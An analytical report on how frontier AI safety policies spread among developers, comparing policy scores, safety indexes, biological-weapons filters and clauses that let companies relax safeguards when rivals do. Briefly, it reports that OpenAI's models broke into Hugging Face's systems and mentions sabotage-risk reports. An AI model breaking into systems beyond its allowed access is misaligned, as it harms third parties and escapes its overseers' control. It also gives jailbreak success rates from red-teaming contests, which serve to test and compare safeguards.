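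DeepSeek's choice of risks suggests that it was following official documents at least as much as it was following Anthropic. Its four risk areas are nearly the same as the four that signatories of the EU's code must always consider, and it calls them "systemic risks", the EU's term, whereas Anthropic's policy is organised around weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had also published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) three months earlier, with preventing loss of control among its principles and an appendix on grading risks. DeepSeek could still have been imitating a rival, because Google DeepMind's framework covers similar risks to the EU's code.

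Counting published safety policies can understate how far safety practices have spread. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, citing safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly done so before. Z.ai said it had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Frontier safety policies normally call for these kinds of measures, but Z.ai had not published such a policy by June.

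### What the later policies copied

METR's comparison roughly measures how closely the later companies followed the early ones. In August 2024, METR listed elements that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, so those three policies include all of them by definition. In December 2025, METR checked twelve policies against nine such elements. The results for the nine later companies are below.

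| Element | Later policies that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on models in use | 9 of 9 | |
| Oversight of how the company applies its policy | 9 of 9 | |
| A plan for updating the policy | 9 of 9 | |
| Protection of model weights | 8 of 9 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 6 of 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 of 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
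| A timetable for testing | 6 of 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 of 9 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing for a model's full capabilities | 4 of 9 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

All nine companies adopted the policy elements that leave them the most freedom, such as oversight arrangements and a plan for revising the policy, but fewer adopted those that could force them to stop. Only G42, Meta and Microsoft included all nine elements, and Cohere included four.

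The last row matters because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look harmless in a test, even though someone who got round the refusals could get dangerous help from it. Developers therefore try to bring out everything the model can do, for instance by testing a version that rarely refuses. A company that skips this step can set a strict threshold and still fail to notice when a model crosses it. Gaps in a policy can also make each other worse. According to METR, xAI's policy has thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but no timetable for the tests the company would need to know when to halt.

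Companies also differed over which dangers to include. Eleven of the twelve cover chemical or biological weapons. Only six cover the automation of AI research, where the worry is that AI could speed up its own development beyond what people can manage. Those six are the first three companies plus Amazon, Magic and Microsoft. Meta did not include it, although its revised framework of April 2026 added loss of control.

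The wording of the policies suggests that later companies had more than one earlier policy to copy. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" is very close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft grades capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and "High" and "Critical" are the names of OpenAI's thresholds. So even a company that was plainly borrowing may have borrowed from a developer other than Anthropic.

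Some of Anthropic's more demanding ideas hardly spread. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 only Anthropic and G42 had committed to having an outsider check whether they follow their own policy. More generally, companies have not adopted most of their rivals' good ideas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) estimates that a company adopting every leading practice among the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median. In a strong race to the top, that gap should be much smaller, because each company could close most of it by copying text its rivals had already published.

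### Which explanation fits the dates

Developers may have adopted safety policies in response to rivals, but the spread has at least four other possible explanations: the White House commitments, METR's advice, government summits and the expectation of new laws. Each explanation implies a different timing for the policies' adoption.

The White House commitments are the easiest explanation to set aside. Seven companies made the same promises on the same day in July 2023. If those promises had led to safety policies, the companies should have published them at similar times. Instead, Anthropic took two months, OpenAI five, Google ten, Meta and Microsoft 19, and Amazon about 19. Inflection never published one. The commitments may have led executives to consider safety, but something else determined when each company acted.

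METR's influence is hard to separate from Anthropic's. METR says it introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic published its policy that September, and METR published its general proposal later the same month. According to Zhang and colleagues, the two had worked on Anthropic's policy together, so the order of publication doesn't show whose idea came first. METR also publishes example policies and offers to help companies write their own, so some of the resemblance between policies may come from a shared adviser rather than from companies reading one another's documents.

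OpenAI's policy is the best evidence of imitation, because it came three months after Anthropic's and before any law required one. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the British government. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government asked the leading developers to set out their safety policies, and it listed "responsible capability scaling" as one of the topics. OpenAI might have written something similar without Anthropic's example, though I think it would probably have taken longer. Some of the work may also have started before Anthropic published, since three months is a short time to plan and write such a policy from nothing.

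Google DeepMind's timing is more ambiguous. It published its framework eight months after Anthropic but in the same month as the Seoul summit, just before Google signed the commitments. If Google already expected to promise a safety framework there, it had a good reason to publish one beforehand.

The Seoul deadline best explains why most of the other companies published policies. In the eight months between Anthropic's policy and the Seoul summit, two of the other fifteen original signatories published one. At that rate, about two of the remaining thirteen would have published over the next ten months, but seven did. Meta published a week before the Paris summit and Microsoft two days before. Anthropic's policy had been public for almost a year and a half by then, and competition alone had not led Meta to publish its own.

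This calculation is rough. It treats the companies as independent, and models were becoming more capable in 2024, which gave all of them more reason to write a policy. But the later count also suggests that the deadline led companies to publish. METR's total was twelve in both March and December 2025, whereas pressure from customers or rivals would probably have continued after the summit. The main alternative explanation is that most of the companies that would ever publish a policy had already done so.

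The prospect of regulation is a weaker explanation for the first wave of policies. All twelve companies had published theirs before the EU finished its code in July 2025 and California passed its law that September. Drafts of the EU code were already public, though, so the expectation of European rules may have contributed. Upcoming regulation seems to explain later revisions better. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching compliance deadlines in America and Europe.

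However, a government deadline and a race to the top can work together. In Seoul the companies agreed to name thresholds, plan safeguards and stop if the safeguards fell short, which closely resembles Anthropic's policy in outline. If no company had already made such a specific promise, governments probably couldn't have obtained one, and the Seoul text might have been as general as the White House commitments. If so, Meta and Microsoft adopted their policies when they did mostly because of the summit, but much of the content came from the three companies that went first. Pressure from rivals may also have encouraged companies to sign, because a large developer that refused to join fifteen others would have stood out.

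Competition seems to have played a moderate part in the spread of the early policies, while the later ones seem to be mainly the result of a public deadline. The effect of competition was weaker than the phrase "race to the top" suggests, but it still mattered. The leading developers had shown that a company could publish such a policy and stay competitive, and without that example governments would have had much less to ask for.

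### Anthropic's own verdict

Anthropic reached its own mixed verdict on its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when it announced the third version. It had originally hoped, among other things, that the policy would create more agreement about the risks and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. Anthropic claims success in encouraging other companies, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within "a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight months to OpenAI's three. It adds that the principles behind these voluntary policies helped to inform laws in California, New York and the EU.

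On the second, it reports that the plan "did not play out in practice", apart from a small effect. Anthropic had expected to strengthen its own safeguards when a model crossed a capability threshold, and to use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. But its tests didn't always show clearly whether a model had crossed one. In May 2025 it switched on its stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason for a company to be careful, but a much weaker argument to put to a rival, who can reply that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous.

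Companies could therefore adopt the same kind of document without agreeing on how dangerous their models were. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness because each signatory chose its own thresholds. If two developers test similar models and disagree about whether they must add safeguards, their policies won't show which developer is right.

Anthropic's account of its influence needs support from outside the company. Its case for building frontier models depends partly on making its rivals safer, so it has a strong interest in finding that they followed its lead. It also published this account when it announced that it was dropping its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't, and that change is easier to defend if the original policy had already done some good. Even its admission of failure partly serves its interest, because if the thresholds didn't get other developers to follow,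 it is easier to justify no longer stopping at them alone.

More basically, Anthropic can see when its rivals published their safety policies but not why. Early drafts, internal emails or testimony from the staff who wrote those policies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta could show whether they were worried about looking worse than Anthropic, answering a request from a government, or finishing work they had already begun. The lawsuit between Musk and Altman made OpenAI's founding emails public, but nothing similar seems to have come out about the origins of its Preparedness Framework.

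## What the policies require and whether companies act on them

Many companies can adopt safety policies that require little, and a company can ignore even a demanding policy. In a December 2025 study, SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, scored how much the twelve published policies require, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

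### How much was left to copy

These scores look worse than they are because SaferAI deliberately chose a standard well above current practice in AI. Comparing the companies is more useful. SaferAI combined the best scores that any of the twelve had earned on each criterion and found that a company could score 54% by copying its peers. Even Anthropic scored 20 percentage points less than that.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the group of leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Only G42 had set up a dedicated management committee for frontier risks. Nvidia promised regular safety drills to test its emergency plans, and Amazon gave the fullest account of how it protects its models from theft.

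| Part of the policy | Median | Best single company | Score from copying every leading practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks the results. Most AI companies didn't copy the examples available in their own industry or those set by banks, airlines and nuclear operators, which have long used risk committees and internal auditors.

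Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a different kind of problem, because a race to the top can't spread practices that no company has developed. Even a company that copied every existing practice would reach only 39%. No company said how likely a severe disaster would have to be before it counted as too likely, and none set a measurable limit on how often a safeguard may fail.

The 54% figure probably overstates what one company could easily achieve. Rules written for one company may not suit another, and a company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to keep its promises. SaferAI also helped to write G42's policy, which came third with 24%. Still, a typical company could have doubled its score by adopting only half of what it lacked.

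SaferAI scored the policies as written, without checking what the companies did. On that basis, Meta scored 21%, just above Google DeepMind's 20%, because Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind hedged more of its promises. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers evidence of how companies behave, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

A company may break a precise policy or do careful work that its policy barely mentions. xAI promised in its policy to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on tests and risks that developers normally publish with a model. Policies also change, and SaferAI found that some commitments had weakened between versions. SaferAI's score for Anthropic applies to the May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

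### What companies disclosed about their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer to measuring what companies do. It covers all sixteen companies that signed the commitments, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The study breaks the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave and whether it runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked.

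OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which large developers share safety work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They averaged 74.4% (about 22 out of 30 points), compared with 40.7% (about 12 points) for the other ten companies.

Joining the Forum may not be why its members keep their promises, because they were different from the other companies to begin with. They are large companies that build powerful models and employ people to test them. Some of the promises make less sense for the other ten companies, which include Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce. Wang and colleagues point out that a company that mostly doesn't develop models has few model weights to protect.

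The Forum's effect is even harder to isolate because all six members were among the first seven companies to sign, in July 2023. Inflection was the only early signatory that wasn't a member, so the effect of membership is hard to separate from that of signing early. Three of the 30 questions also concern sharing information with other companies or through a forum, and belonging to the Forum is evidence of that. If membership earned all six companies those three points and no other company got any of them, it would account for 10 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. A better test would compare each company before and after it joined, as King and Lenox tried to do with chemical companies.

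A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises was about reporting to the public. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero. But a careful company has more reason to say little about security than about any other subject.

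The scores therefore mainly measure disclosure, and reflect conduct only indirectly. They also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as much if the White House had never asked. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, saying what they have done about each one.

### The AI Safety Index over three editions

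Tracking whether companies are improving requires the same measurements on several dates, and the AI Safety Index comes closest to providing them. Its panel of outside experts grades companies on their tests, their models' behaviour and their governance as well as their policies. The table compares the seven companies that appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A score of 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and 0 is an F.

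| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| **Average of these three** | **2.17** | **2.35** | **2.32** |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| **Average of these four** | **0.82** | **1.10** | **0.83** |
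| **Gap between the averages** | **1.35** | **1.25** | **1.49** |

The leaders improved a little in the second half of 2025 and then stopped. Nearly all of the improvement came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which moved closer to Anthropic, as one would expect in a race to the top among the three. Anthropic stayed where it was. In Amodei's version of the race, the leader must find a new practice once its rivals have copied the last one, but the Index shows no sign that Anthropic pulled ahead again.

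The other four companies, except Meta, gained in December but had lost almost all of those gains by July. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The gap between the two groups was wider in July 2026 than a year earlier. Two later additions to the Index also scored badly. Alibaba fell from 0.98 to 0.87, and Mistral entered in last place with 0.33.

The leading companies' grades have improved over a longer period. In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment, in late 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum. By 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both reached a C.

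Small changes in these scores are weak evidence of a change in safety practice. The grades average the judgements of a few experts, who each decide how much each piece of evidence matters, and one panellist was new in 2026. That edition also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if its behaviour hadn't changed. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is more a policy position than a safety practice.

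xAI's fall is too large to dismiss in this way. The new indicators are in a category where xAI already had an F. Its grade for governance went from D to F, and its grade for sharing information from C to D. It had also stopped answering the institute's survey, so some of the decline may reflect less disclosure. DeepSeek's score is already out of date in one respect, because it predates the company's safety policy.

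The risk assessment category is the most informative about what companies test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities that could help with biological or cyber terrorism. A year later, Meta was also testing more, both internally and with outsiders. The reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, and little or nothing to assess from Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

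Meanwhile, the leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, both dropped from a B to a C+ for risk assessment between December 2025 and July 2026. None of the nine companies had run an uplift trial with novices on the flagship model the panel examined, and almost none had arranged a genuinely independent review of its tests. Anthropic has complained that laboratory trials finish too late to be useful. That is a reasonable defence of the missing trials, but it doesn't explain the lack of independent review.

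Anthropic's grade for its written policy rose from C+ to B- over the same months, while its testing got weaker. We would expect this of a company that is in both races at once. The other two leaders fit the pattern less well. OpenAI's policy grade didn't change, and Google DeepMind's fell while its testing grade held steady. Anthropic's results are consistent with the theory, but one company over seven months is weak evidence.

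### Filters against biological weapons

Classifiers that block help with biological weapons are a good test of whether a burdensome safeguard spreads among developers, because they have to run on every relevant conversation and they annoy legitimate customers when they block harmless requests. Anthropic began using its version in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. By the end of that summer, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their best models might give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and all four companies were relying on safeguards to prevent it.

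An expensive safeguard spread among these four companies in a few months, whereas the much cheaper safety policy had taken about a year and a half to get from Anthropic to xAI. If imitation were the main cause, the policy should have spread faster. Rising capability explains the timing better, although Anthropic's example may have made the decision to adopt the safeguard easier.

Developers also helped one another. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) set out the kinds of safeguards developers could use and noted that they had committed to testing and sharing such measures. This help can't be the whole explanation, because xAI wasn't one of the Forum's six members in the White House study.

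How much a filter hinders scientists depends on how accurately it separates dangerous requests from ordinary science. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that, in the company's earlier research, the systems of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than test questions that concealed a biological hazard. The filters hindered scientists and often missed the hazards. A rival developer could win those scientists' business by loosening its filter, which could start a race to the bottom.

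Competition can also push developers to make filters more accurate. In September 2026, xAI announced in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) that Grok 4.6 had outperformed every other model on a LatchBio test of refusing disguised hazards while still completing routine biological work. This is a good test to compete on, because a developer can't win it by refusing everything. Companies naturally publicise the tests they win, but xAI, which had received a failing grade in the AI Safety Index two months earlier, apparently thought a good result on biological safety was worth advertising. This is one of the clearer signs of a race to the top reaching a company outside the leading three.

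Practice varies more outside these four companies. Z.ai says it now screens risky requests. Reviewers for the Index credited Meta with strong threat modelling but considered its policy inadequate on chemical and biological risks. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had disclosed so little testing that outsiders could hardly tell whether their models needed such a filter. Since a dangerous test result normally triggers the safeguard, a developer that doesn't test may never have to pay for one.

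Smaller developers can't easily adopt someone else's classifier, either. LatchBio's study found that the freely available ones are inadequate. A filter is also little help once a developer has published its model's weights. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* found models with published weights to be broadly similar to closed ones in capability and safety, except on biological risks, where they scored notably lower. Filters may explain part of the closed models' advantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

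### How well the safeguards hold

Two companies can both have a filter and still offer very different levels of protection. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them between models. Any single measurement may also soon be out of date. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that models' scores on its refusal test shift from one day to the next, which it takes as evidence that developers are adjusting their systems.

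Subject to those limits, the best recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. It measures how often attempts to get help with biological or chemical weapons get past the safeguards of 54 models. The results for three models released in November 2026 are below. Lower figures are better.

| Model | Biological: attempts that succeeded | Chemical: attempts that succeeded |
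|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 5.7% |

On biological weapons, Google DeepMind's safeguards failed about twice as often as those of OpenAI's stronger model, and on chemical weapons about four times as often. Both companies are in the top three of the AI Safety Index, and in July the panel had given both a C for current harms. Those grades covered earlier models and many other issues, but the comparison shows that companies with the same broad grade can differ widely on specific risks.

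Even a small failure rate matters if someone can keep trying. At 2.9%, about one attempt in 34 would succeed, and at 6.2%, about one in 16. The stronger safeguard therefore gives the company roughly twice as many chances to notice a suspicious user and close the account before an attempt succeeds. Succeeding in the test is much easier than building a working weapon, so these figures are better for comparing developers than for estimating the danger.

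Gray Swan found a wider range in a twelve-day public contest in November 2026. More than 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once, and 2.8% of all attempts worked. Among the 24 models ranked, the success rate ran from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for a model from Nvidia. The contest and the biological test measure different things, so their percentages aren't comparable, but both show that developers are far from a common standard.

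*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise calls safeguards "wildly uneven". OpenAI's low failure rate protects the public much less if another company's similarly capable model is easier to misuse. The low rate still helps when the alternatives are less capable, so the companies with the strongest models have the most reason to have the strongest safeguards.

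No company seems to have broken a promise by having these failure rates. SaferAI found that none of the twelve policies committed the company to a measurable limit, such as keeping successful attempts below 1%, and the July 2026 Index still described numerical thresholds as rare. A developer whose safeguards fail 6% of the time can claim to have kept its policy as easily as one whose safeguards fail 3% of the time. If one company published a maximum failure rate and let outsiders check whether it met that limit, its rivals would have a specific figure to match, and their customers could see whether they did.

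## Safety promises that were weakened or tied to rivals' conduct

A developer that finds a safety promise too burdensome can rewrite it instead of breaking it. Frontier safety policies are voluntary, and all twelve that METR compared include a plan for updating them. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Some revisions made the policies stricter, and others dropped rules that had done little good. The revisions that matter for a race to the bottom either loosened a promise because of competitors or added a clause that would let the company loosen one later, depending on what rivals do.

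### Exceptions for careless rivals

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, already contained such a clause, but it was very narrow. According to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund's analysis for GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was "a clearly bad actor" racing so recklessly towards a global catastrophe that someone had to stop it with the help of AI.

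The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. It now applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. As Zvi quotes the clause, Anthropic "might" then lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not include this change in its list of the most notable changes in that version.

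Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025, in the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would benefit society much less if only one company adopted them, and said that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. Under Meta's first framework, published the same month, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely" enable one of the disasters on Meta's list, so it could drop out of that category if a competitor had a similar model. DeepSeek's tiers work in much the same way.

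The best-known clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, which came out that April. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not protect it comparably, OpenAI could lower its own requirements for that kind of risk, on four conditions:

1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival really has done this.
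2. It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, condensed the clause to "we may adjust our requirements" and gave the conditions in the next sentence. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. The worry was reasonable, but OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's at the time. Anthropic's clause let it lower its safeguards when a rival was only about to cross a threshold, and set no minimum for them.

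The second condition is weaker than it looks because OpenAI would apply it only to its own decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's unprotected model has created a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and that each further company to relax its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each company could truthfully say that it was adding very little risk, but if four of them did it, the risk would rise to 7%.

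The fourth condition is also difficult to meet, since there is no agreed way to compare two companies' safeguards. If OpenAI applied the condition strictly, it would find the clause hard to use, but a loose reading would let the company choose a comparison that suited it.

Rivals' conduct also matters in a less conspicuous part of the framework. Before a model's release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning similarly capable models that other companies have released and how well those companies protect them. The four conditions don't apply to this judgement, so a careless rival could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering any requirement or telling anyone.

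The same revised document that lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if rivals do also contains some of the clearest written evidence of a race to the top. In its footnotes, OpenAI says that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) may not have contained much to loosen. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, describes the new version as better organised than the old one, but notes that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

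### Whether OpenAI has used its clause

OpenAI can't properly use the clause without announcing it, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it hasn't used it. The most likely time to use it was the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defended the release by arguing that Astra's own safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later with the model, described stronger protections than earlier models had. Neither document cited a competitor's conduct to justify the release.

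The clause also seems to have been in force at the time, because OpenAI applied the April 2025 text's definition of Critical to Astra. But the company had already decided to replace that text. On 18 August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and it had paused some training, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

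None of these announcements indicates whether the clause will remain. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, yet it released Astra before finishing the rewrite. This suggests that capabilities can quickly advance beyond what a company planned for when it scheduled its rules, even when the company is also adding safeguards.

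The law may have little effect on whether the clause stays. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but OpenAI has designated a separate document for that purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. Anthropic did the same with its Frontier Compliance Framework. Both companies can therefore revise their older, more ambitious policies without necessarily changing the documents that regulators will read.

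### Anthropic's smaller revisions

By Anthropic's own account, its early revisions mostly had nothing to do with rivals. The October 2024 version changed how often it had to run its full set of dangerous-capability tests, requiring a new round after six months' worth of improvements to a trained model instead of three. A large increase in the computing power behind a model still triggered testing. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline, and said the extra days had made them better. In its view, a short interval forced teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests.

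That argument is sensible, but the same disclosure shows how a company can resolve a breach by changing the rule. Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of its policy. Besides running tests late, it had replaced some placeholder tasks, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and not designed one set of tests to establish the required safety margin. It said it would improve its practice on the missing techniques, but it changed or clarified the rule for the other three. It judged that none of the four had created more than minimal risk, which may well be right.

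In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for its next level of safeguards before it built models that needed the current level. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had once cited this promise to a critic as proof that the policy placed real constraints on the company. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same policy revision added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons.

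Anthropic reached that level two months later, in May 2025. The same month, it narrowed what the accompanying security measures had to withstand. Under the earlier text, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", employees with unusual skill whom a government had recruited or coerced. Under the revision, it no longer had to stop other sophisticated insiders or other insiders compromised by a state.

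Anthropic argued that the main danger from a model that can help with weapons is large numbers of people getting past its filters. It said they are more likely to do this with a clever prompt than through stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is persuasive for amateurs making known weapons, but less so for a state that wants the model for itself. Anthropic did not think the models of 2025 were worth protecting against states.

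In a third case, Anthropic had promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would write a detailed argument that the risks were acceptable. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3 of its safety policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had separately begun to publish reports on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, so some of the promised analysis did appear.

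Within eleven months, Anthropic loosened three rules shortly before they would have become demanding. Pressure to keep releasing models could explain this, but so could staff examining a rule most closely, and finding its mistakes, just before they have to follow it. The timing alone can't show which explanation is right, but under either one, a rule that always changes at that point does little to restrain a company.

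### What version 3 changed

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a complete rewrite. Anthropic summarised the previous version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That commitment made pausing the default, but it was never quite the unconditional promise that people often describe, because it had an exception for careless rivals.

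| | Before version 3 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or release, unless the exception for rivals applies | No promise to pause, except in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Protection of weights against theft by states | A requirement for more dangerous future models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing filters and security for models that could help with weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
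| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and the riskiest internal ones |
| Plans | Safeguards set out in levels | A published Roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself against |

Anthropic's main reason was the collective action argument, that a careful developer which pauses alone may hand the lead to careless ones. A second reason, according to Williams and Freund, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive upgrade or even a pause. Feasibility was also a factor. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, stressed how hard the existing level of safeguards had been to put in place, and said that no one could currently reach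 the highest level of security in the scale Anthropic uses.

Only the first of these reasons concerns competitors. Without rivals, Anthropic would still have had a reason to avoid declaring thresholds, and it still couldn't have built security that nobody knows how to build, but it could have waited. So competition probably explains why Anthropic gave up the pause, and the other two problems help explain why it rewrote so much else at the same time.

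Anthropic said no rival had yet forced it to act. It was reacting to what a challenger might do, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the third version four times. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company, the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It is stricter in that it now covers weapons about as bad as COVID-19, not only those far worse. But a model now reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist through the whole process, whereas before it only had to help significantly.

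Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, also strengthened one commitment and weakened another. Anthropic must now tell the public when it has redacted a Risk Report. It must show the complete text to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read it. Anthropic attributed the change in employee access to the sensitivity of some of the information and the growth of its workforce.

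### What Anthropic now promises about competitors

Appendix A of the policy sets out three scenarios in which competitors' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic.

| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
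| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
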